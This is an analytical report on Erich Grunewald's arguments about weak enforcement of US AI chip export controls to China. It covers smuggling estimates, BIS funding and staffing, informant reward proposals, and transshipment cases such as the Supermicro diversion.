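# Erich Grunewald on weak enforcement of US AI chip export controls and how to fix it

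## Grunewald's position and the evidence on how many chips are smuggled

AI chips are the high-performance processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and its H100 is the usual point of comparison. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China, mainly because it fears that advanced AI could help the Chinese military and intelligence services. Chips still reach China because traders buy them legally in a third country and send them on without authorisation, which is called diversion or, when the destination is China, simply smuggling. Nobody has a reliable count of these chips.

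Erich Grunewald researches the governance of computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and was previously a software engineer. Since 2023, Grunewald has argued, alone and with co-authors, that US export controls on AI chips are worth having but that weak enforcement undermines them.

### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine whether an export needs a licence based on the goods, the recipient and the destination. In October 2022 BIS barred exports to China of chips that roughly matched or beat Nvidia's A100 on both computing performance and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird 2023), Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800,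 versions of the A100 and H100 with slower interconnect that it could legally sell in China. In October 2023 BIS banned those too, and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

US policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and never did. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then China had its own reasons to restrict H20 imports, and it did so.

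In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for China case by case for the H200, a more powerful chip in the same family as the H100. Approvals far outnumbered shipments. House records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August a limited number reached ByteDance and Tencent. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each firm up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland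 China.

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Sellers also need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on BIS's "total processing performance" scale, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

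In December 2026, Nvidia's H200 can go to China under licence, but its newer Blackwell chips cannot. The main smuggling corridor, through Southeast Asia, has come under licensing for the first time since BIS dropped the diffusion rule. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year, which would keep the Blackwell restriction in place for at least 18 months.

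### What Grunewald claims

In the post *How banned AI chips end up in China*, published on Substrate in May 2026, Grunewald writes that smuggling seriously weakens the controls but does not make them ineffective overall. Grunewald also grants that there is a strong case for prioritizing controls on chip-making.

Much of the argument depends on smuggled chips making up about a third of China's computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's. Both figures match the estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Together they imply that China holds only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, smuggled chips included, and would hold about 6 percent without them. Even at the top of Epoch's range, where smuggled chips provide most of China's computing power, the country's share would be around 13 percent. These calculations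 are rough and leave out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but they explain how someone can think that smuggling is extensive and that the controls still constrain China.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, reject the conclusion that the controls had failed, which many commentators drew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two widely noted models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023 and which fell only 10 to 30 percent short of the chips on sale elsewhere. The effective restrictions were too recent to have done much. Grunewald and Fist also argue that better chips would have produced better models, and they quote DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips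 are the problem".

The first point, that the controls have not had time to work, gets weaker every year, and three years have now passed since October 2023. The founder's complaint is better evidence, because a company that could get all the smuggled chips it wanted would have little reason to complain.

The concession about chip-making probably reflects how much more a diverted machine can add to China's chip supply than a diverted server. A server typically adds eight processors, while a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can help a factory produce chips for years. Smuggling also matters more when China's own chips are scarce and poor, so the case for enforcing the chip rules depends partly on the equipment rules working.

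### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

Grunewald's first estimates, made in October 2023 with Michael Aird, then acting co-director of IAPS, were small. The two guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. They thought that people linked to the Chinese state could bring in about 5,500 in 2025 if they set out to smuggle on a large scale. This second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000.

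Later that month, Grunewald and Tim Fist, a researcher with an engineering background in AI chips, published a companion paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled each year. In a later summary, Grunewald and Fist put their median for 2024 at 12,500 chips, again assuming a concerted effort. They offered the numbers mainly to show that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

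They also wrote that the yearly total should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips, well below what a single AI laboratory needs. By that standard, the controls have failed by a wide margin. Grunewald's more forgiving verdict in 2026 uses a different measure, China's computing power relative to everyone else's. I think the second measure is better because controls can be useful even if some chips get through, but it is a change from the original standard.

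By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist no longer treated a concerted smuggling effort as hypothetical. Their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They gave four kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

One piece of evidence is that Chinese traders have a long record of evading American export restrictions. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. This shows that the networks and willingness to smuggle chips exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI chips are smuggled.

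Chinese firms also had a motive to smuggle. Of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one Nvidia could legally export to China. Again, this is evidence of demand rather than of smuggling, because Chinese firms had bought plenty of American chips legally before the rules tightened, and the other 20 models could have been trained on those.

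Press investigations provide more direct evidence. Six news outlets had independently found large-scale smuggling, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and one Chinese start-up founder thought that China held more than 100,000 H100s. I find the price most telling. Reporters found that smuggled chips cost not much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would be unusual if they were scarce and hard to smuggle.

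Finally, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips, which is evidently where their figure of "around 100,000" comes from. That estimate is fragile, because only some sellers on one of the three sites stated their stock. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and suspect that some listings were fake, though they also think that the largest deals never appear online.

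### How the model works

Grunewald and Fist turned this into an estimate using a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the modeller sets a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals. Their simulation covered two routes.

In the shell-company route, smugglers set up firms with little or no real business, buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. Grunewald and Fist's model estimates this flow from the number of sellers in China and their average sales. For the number of sellers, they started from the roughly 70 that the *Wall Street Journal* had found advertising online and allowed for half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. For average sales, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller.

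In the cloud-company route, smugglers run a real cloud business as a front, order chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and send part of the order to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were one to ten such fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them.

They then assigned a 75 percent chance that the shell-company route was the only major one in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that both routes were in use. They assigned the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong, which they modelled as noise.

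With so much weight on shell companies, a hand calculation gets surprisingly near the published answer. As an illustration only, take the middle of each range in the multiplicative sense, so that the top is as many times larger than the middle as the middle is than the bottom. That gives about 75 sellers and about 130 chips a month:

75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year

The simulation is more elaborate than this, but its median of 140,000 is not mysterious. It depends heavily on that 130.

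The weak part of the estimate is the figure of 130 chips a month per seller. Grunewald and Fist report that sellers in the news stories averaged around 200 chips a year, or about 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. Using 17 instead of 130 lowers the total to roughly 15,000. They went higher because a few sellers handle far more than the average, with single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips on record. That is a fair reason, but if most of the 75 sellers moved 200 chips a year, the other 22 or so would have had to move 4,800 each to reach 117,000. The press had found one deal of that size. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

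More generally, they expect their numbers to understate how hard smuggling is, because they looked for ways it could succeed and not for ways it could fail. This bias pushes their estimate up. On the 2024 evidence alone, I would have put more weight on figures in the tens of thousands than their median reflects.

### Epoch AI's larger estimate

Later evidence gives more support to the high figure. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Grunewald and Fist's 140,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one new Blackwell chip counts as more than one. Epoch's total also covers all smuggling through 2025, while Grunewald and Fist's figure covers a single year.

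Epoch AI made the comparison properly, year by year and in both units. It included a 2025 projection by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, that builds on the Grunewald and Fist figure.

| Median (90% interval) | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
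| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch's chip counts for 2024 are close to Grunewald and Fist's. How much this agreement confirms depends on how Epoch made its estimates, which use two methods. One half of its model estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller. For this half, Epoch reused Grunewald and Fist's range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and, in most periods, their range of sales per seller. This half therefore has the same weakness as their estimate, and its agreement with them confirms very little. Grunewald and Fist also gave feedback on Epoch's report.

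The other half is new and starts from Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions, compiled from indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gives a median of 530,000, compared with 700,000 from the resale side. The detection rate is a guess based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch acknowledges that it could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80. But the allegations don't depend on Grunewald's assumptions. If even half of them are true, well over 100,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

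The database also suggests that Grunewald and Fist may have been roughly right about the total, but partly for the wrong reason. Two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of its 157,000 chips. Both involve bulk orders through a large intermediary, which is much closer to the cloud-company route than to dozens of small sellers. Neither case is settled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the low end of Epoch's estimate of how many Megaspeed chips reached China is zero.

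C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips likely reach users in China through three pathways, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. It identified the pathways using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

### Nvidia's denial and Huang's testimony

Nvidia, the company best placed to know, disputed all of this for a long time. In May 2025, a month before Grunewald and Fist published their estimate, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in Taipei that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025) reported his reasoning that Nvidia's latest systems weigh nearly two tonnes and that its customers know the rules and police themselves. The argument about weight was weak even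 then, because freight companies move heavier things every day and most of the smuggling that reporters had described involved H100 cards and ordinary servers.

Huang gave up the denial on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed, with regret, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement. He also testified that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. If that is right, he knew of the investigation when he told Bloomberg that there was no evidence. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, the month after the interview.

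In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Grunewald would presumably agree with the second point.

The testimony establishes that chips are being smuggled, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted, but not how many. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire writes that Huang "could not, or would not" tell them. McGuire thinks a real count would require investigators to go through Nvidia and all of its customers and establish how many chips went to each data centre.

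## Why BIS cannot police the trade, and the case for money, intelligence and informants

The investigators for a count like the one McGuire describes would come largely from BIS, which has few to spare. In mid-2025 it had about 150 criminal investigators to cover all controlled goods, from aircraft parts to Nvidia servers. Grunewald starts with this shortage when he explains why smuggling succeeds. BIS took on far more work after 2022 without enough extra funding, so it can't go looking for smuggled chips and has to rely on sellers to notice and report them.

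### More work for the same money

BIS's workload grew in 2022 with the sanctions it helps to run over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and with the first chip controls that October. In *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, a 2024 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Grunewald and Samuel Hammond write that annual licence applications had doubled to 40,000 in a decade. That pressure has since eased a little. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, though a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work.

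The claim about money holds for recent years but is shakier over a longer period. BIS received $191 million in each of the fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025, so its budget shrank in real terms just as the chip controls arrived. Grunewald and Hammond also write that the budget for "core activities" had been essentially flat for over a decade after adjusting for inflation. But GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that BIS's total funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Prices rose by about a third over that period, so real funding grew by around half. The two claims are compatible only if most of the growth went to activities that Grunewald and Hammond don't count as core, and they don't define the term.

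Grunewald and Fist also understate BIS's enforcement budget, which they give as $55 million in 2024 and describe as having fallen in real terms over seven years. Their number matches the line for enforcement spending classified as defence-related in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024). The whole enforcement unit had $86 million and 247 positions that year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The seven-year decline is also uncertain, because the defence-related share can shrink when BIS merely reclassifies money.

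The staffing figures are better supported. Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers, the officials who inspect buyers abroad, for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One of the six covers Southeast Asia and Australasia alone. BIS had two Mandarin speakers as of May 2024, up from one the year before. In its 2026 budget request, BIS put the number of officers worldwide at 12 and called that "far too few". In fiscal 2025 these officers carried out most of BIS's 1,840 end-use checks, which are visits to confirm who has a product and what they use it for. They averaged about 135 checks each, across every type of controlled good.

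BIS investigators in the United States are just as busy. Field agents averaged 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads seeking money often make such claims, so the caseload comparison is stronger evidence that the unit is understaffed.

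BIS's tools are also old. Grunewald and Hammond write that agents were enforcing the controls with what amounted to Google searches and giant spreadsheets, and they consider better technology BIS's greatest need. Dorsey (2025) writes in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* that BIS's main computer systems date from 2006 and 2008. For 2025, BIS requested $3.5 million to modernise its systems but also proposed cutting about $5.3 million from IT and telecommunications contracts, as part of savings that exactly offset inflation.

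### Smugglers' profits and BIS's budget

Grunewald and Fist compare BIS's resources with those of the smugglers. They assume that smugglers sell 100,000 chips a year, near the low end of what they think likely, at 1.3 times the normal price. On a $30,000 H100, the markup is $9,000:

100,000 chips × $9,000 = $900 million
$900 million ÷ $55 million ≈ 16

They conclude that smugglers can probably spend more than 15 times as much on smuggling as BIS can spend on enforcing the chip controls. If BIS's full enforcement budget of $86 million is counted, the ratio falls to about 10.

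Even the ratio of 10 compares smugglers' gross profit with BIS's budget, rather than what each side spends on the chip trade. Smugglers pay for brokers, freight and rented warehouses out of the $900 million, and presumably keep much of the rest. BIS spends only some of its $86 million on chips, since the same agents also pursue gun-runners and people who ship drone parts to Iran. The first error makes the ratio too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody knows the size of either. The $900 million does show how much money there is to attract new smugglers when BIS catches the old ones.

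The same paper points out, more persuasively, that setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. Tripling BIS's budget would not close that gap, which is a reason to seek better information as well as more agents.

### Would more enforcement pay for itself?

Grunewald and Fist argue that a bigger budget would probably cost taxpayers nothing. They supported a White House proposal to raise BIS's budget by $122 million for fiscal 2026. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s would cover the increase:

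2,100 chips × $30,000 × 2 = $126 million

That is less than 2 percent of the 140,000 chips they think smugglers moved in 2024. Their precedent for large fines is the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same case to House appropriators in April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

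The latest full-year figures support them. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the head of BIS enforcement, testified that the unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. A year earlier the same categories came to about $30 million, roughly a third of the unit's cost. Income swings this much because it depends on a few big settlements. In 2025 the design-software maker Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties.

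Cadence and Seagate are large companies with a lot to lose in the United States, as is Applied Materials, which agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. None of the three cases involved AI chips. A Malaysian shell company, by contrast, has few assets and may have disappeared before BIS identifies it. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) concedes that small foreign resellers may be unable to pay and that fining them can require help from a foreign government. The 2,100-chip calculation therefore works only if BIS catches companies that can pay, fines them the maximum, and would not have caught them without the extra money.

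Peters also asked Congress to raise the maximum penalty, which is currently twice the transaction's value or about $374,000, whichever is greater. He contrasted this with about $1.2 million per violation under the arms-export law. For chips, the current limit already exceeds $1.2 million on any order above 20 H100s, so collecting fines is a bigger problem than the size of the maximum.

Another problem is that fines go to the Treasury, so BIS can't use them to hire more agents unless Congress appropriates the money. Enforcement may well pay for itself over a decade, but national security is a safer argument for funding it, and it is the other half of Grunewald and Fist's case.

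### What Congress has provided

Congress gave BIS less money than the White House requested for fiscal 2026. Grunewald and Fist cite a request of $313 million, but the detailed submission asked for $303 million. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that a Senate committee offered $211 million. The act that President Trump signed in January 2026 provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

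| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement unit | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million | – |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The enforcement budget was $87 million for 2025, the figure Peters gives, and $122 million for fiscal 2026, as Kessler's testimony shows. Some coverage in 2026 wrongly gives $122 million for 2025. The mistake is easy to make because $122 million was also the increase the White House first proposed for the whole of BIS.

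Enforcement funding has therefore grown about 40 percent in a year, and Grunewald's description of shrinking funds is out of date. But the unit is still short of staff. BIS asked for 226 new enforcement positions for 2026 and got about 50. If all of those went to investigators, the average caseload would fall from 23 to around 17. Kessler also reported 25 enforcement officials overseas, and the 2027 request would raise that to 65.

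The House bill for 2027 includes the full $450 million requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $414.2 million. The Senate text was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

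### Help from the intelligence agencies

Grunewald and Fist also propose a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and analysts from American intelligence agencies, which have long experience of tracking drug traffickers and weapons programmes. The team would map smuggling networks, estimate how many chips pass through each country, warn of shipments about to leave and help build legal cases. The Director of National Intelligence would also make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection, so that agencies could justify spending time on it.

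BIS already has a unit that receives intelligence, but its main job is to inform decisions on licence applications. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that this was little use against chip smugglers, who don't apply for licences, and that few other people applied either while the chips were banned outright for China. Licensing now covers H200 sales to China and many shipments to Southeast Asia, so the unit should matter more than it did, though it still won't find smugglers who don't apply.

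The proposal would cost BIS little, but Grunewald and Fist don't say which other intelligence work should get lower priority. They also don't discuss secrecy at length. BIS may learn exactly where a shipment is going from an intercepted message that it can't use in court, or that is too sensitive to share with the company about to sell the chips.

### Paying informants

Insiders can often supply evidence without that difficulty, and Grunewald has argued, both alone and with Fist, for paying them. The proposal is modelled on a programme that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. People whose information leads to a large penalty receive 10 to 30 percent of it. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion.

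Chip smuggling suits this approach because single orders are large. A $100 million order could bring a $200 million fine, which would mean an award of $20 million to $60 million for a distributor's employee or a data centre technician who noticed the servers leaving. Some insiders come forward even without an award. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the proposed programme notes that an anonymous tip led Singapore's police to arrest three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

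Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would pay informants awards on the SEC's scale for penalties above $1 million, protect them from retaliation and let foreigners claim awards too. Penalties would go into a fund that pays for the awards and the programme's running costs, so in this case BIS would keep some of what it collects. The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026 (Fang 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). The law-firm site whistleblower.law lists it as pending in the House.

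Rewards worth millions could attract many weak or invented tips. The SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports, and the $1 million threshold would discourage trivial claims. Slow review is harder to prevent. Grunewald warns that long waits have weakened other programmes, since few people will risk a career for a reward that might take ten years to arrive. The bill gives BIS 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation.

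The agents who would have to meet that deadline already have more leads than they can follow. IAPS replies that insiders' tips would be better than the leads BIS gets now, and that the fund could pay for investigating them. But the fund might take a year or two to fill. IAPS also wants to limit what BIS can spend the fund on, because an agency funded by fines has a reason to impose unjust ones.

Grunewald considers foreign violators the most serious difficulty. If BIS can't collect from a reseller in Malaysia, the informant gets nothing and has little reason to speak. The programme would work best against large firms with American assets, and such firms may matter more than Grunewald knew in 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. They have not been convicted, but a scheme of that size would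 have had many potential witnesses. However, the case is criminal, and under the version of the bill that IAPS analysed, only civil penalties could go into the fund.

Grunewald and Fist would add *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Such suits accounted for about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under its main anti-fraud law in fiscal 2022. They would take more work off BIS than tips do, because the Justice Department could take over a case or leave the informant to pursue it. But they are legally less secure, because a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. An appeal was under way when Grunewald wrote about them in June 2025.

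## Shell companies, transshipment hubs and rented computing

BIS needs informants partly because companies that sell AI chips often lose track of the chips after a sale or two. According to Grunewald, several companies handle a chip before it reaches a data centre, smugglers pose as legitimate buyers, and sellers have little reason to check buyers closely.

### How a chip reaches its buyer

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. These companies sell the servers to distributors or directly to users such as AI laboratories and cloud providers. Distributors may sell to resellers, who may sell to other resellers. On a large order, Nvidia, the server builder and the buyer often negotiate together, so Nvidia knows who the buyer claims to be. When a reseller sells a few servers from stock, Nvidia may never learn the customer's name.

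Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after a distributor has sold the chips. Smugglers have relabelled boxes of chips as tea or toys before sending them on to China. People in the trade told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often send servers to Hong Kong and then take them over the border to Shenzhen.

Some smugglers buy from companies higher up the supply chain. One told *The Information*, a technology news site, that they had obtained thousands of chips through "strong personal relationships" with sales staff at firms like Dell and Supermicro. Chinese retailers also advertise servers made by the Chinese company Inspur that contain banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that smugglers bring in loose components for assembly in China.

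### An order for 2,400 H100s

*The Information* pieced together one large deal in 2024 from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, distributors and Nvidia employees. A company in eastern China wanted 300 servers containing about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $400,000 per server. It could not order them under its own name, so it went to a broker in Malaysia.

The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The servers stayed there for some weeks, so that any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find them, before going on to China.

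This buyer would have passed every ordinary check, because the company existed, the address was real and the servers were at the location listed in the paperwork. An inspection soon after delivery shows only where the servers are that day.

This account comes from reporters, not a court, but American prosecutors have since described much the same method, on a larger scale, in the Supermicro case.

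### Singapore, Malaysia and the other hubs

Grunewald and Fist write that exports to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, after a sharp rise that began shortly after the United States banned the A800 and H800. This is the best-known statistic about transshipment, but it is one of the weakest because it measures invoices, and the paper is wrong to call it exports. The paper's own endnote gives Nvidia's explanation that customers use Singapore for billing and that under 2 percent of revenue came from chips shipped there.

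Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so the gap is between roughly $23 billion and less than $2.6 billion. Nvidia's reply rules out that Singapore itself took in an implausible number of chips. But it doesn't show where the rest went, and smugglers can use a Singapore billing address as easily as other buyers can.

Grunewald and Fist also argue that Southeast Asia had too few AI companies to need so many chips. Only 300 were founded there between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany. This is poor evidence too, because a data centre in Malaysia can serve customers anywhere, and the number of new firms in a region is a weak guide to how many chips it needs.

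In the $390 million case in Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misrepresenting the final destination of servers that went to Malaysia. Singapore can prosecute that kind of deception without having to enforce American export law.

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, would now need a permit. This helps customs officers stop honestly declared shipments with the wrong papers, but is less useful against servers in unmarked boxes.

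C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, from unaccredited companies and as part of much larger contracts. The average price of about $30,000 per chip is close to what an H100 normally costs, which fits earlier press reports that smuggled chips carry only a small markup.

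These amounts are tiny compared with estimates of total smuggling, which run to hundreds of thousands of chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named outright, so its work documents the routes well but is poor evidence of the volume. Its findings also show a limit of country-by-country controls, since India is on one of the routes C4ADS found but is not among the five countries that BIS brought under licensing in November 2026.

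### What sellers have to know

Grunewald largely blames the law for the sellers' lack of curiosity. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the export rules wilfully, which roughly means knowing that its conduct is illegal. For civil fines, Grunewald wrote in the 2026 Substrate post that BIS must show the seller had knowledge of the violation. But a year earlier, Grunewald and Fist wrote that BIS can fine a company without such proof, though it is reportedly reluctant to.

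The two accounts probably describe different situations. A company that ships a banned chip to China without a licence has broken the rules regardless of what it knew. If it instead sells the chip to a buyer in Malaysia, where no licence is needed, and the buyer later sends it to China, the company has generally done nothing wrong, and BIS would usually have to show that it knew where the chip was going in order to fine it. Most smuggling has been of this second kind, so Grunewald's argument still holds, though he states it too broadly in the post.

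Under the EAR, a company can be treated as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and BIS can infer that awareness when the company deliberately avoids the facts. But knowledge is hard to prove, and BIS has few people to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into red flags and a violation follows.

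Nvidia has replied that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Nvidia has a point. Grunewald and Fist warned that widespread smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to the hub countries, and in November 2026 it did. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, so it bears most of the cost of such restrictions. A small reseller bears almost none of that cost and keeps the profit on the illicit sale, so the incentive argument is much stronger for resellers than for Nvidia.

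The November rule also makes sellers themselves liable if they ship advanced chips to Malaysia without a required licence. BIS no longer has to prove what the seller knew about the final destination.

### The Supermicro case

The case against three men associated with Supermicro is the best available test of how well a seller's own checks work. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from March 2026, the Department of Justice identifies the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

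Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often mistake for the amount smuggled. In the release, prosecutors put a figure on only one diversion, of at least $510 million worth of servers over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

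Supermicro's staff had to approve the allocations of servers, and its compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. According to prosecutors, the defendants used false documents to get the approvals and got past the audit by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers. A security camera later filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and reports that Sun is also accused of lying to the Commerce officer.

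Prosecutors do not describe any shipment that these checks stopped. The audit made the scheme more expensive and left evidence, but it came three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. It also relied on labels and boxes, which are easy to fake. An auditor who had asked to see the servers running would have exposed the scheme at once.

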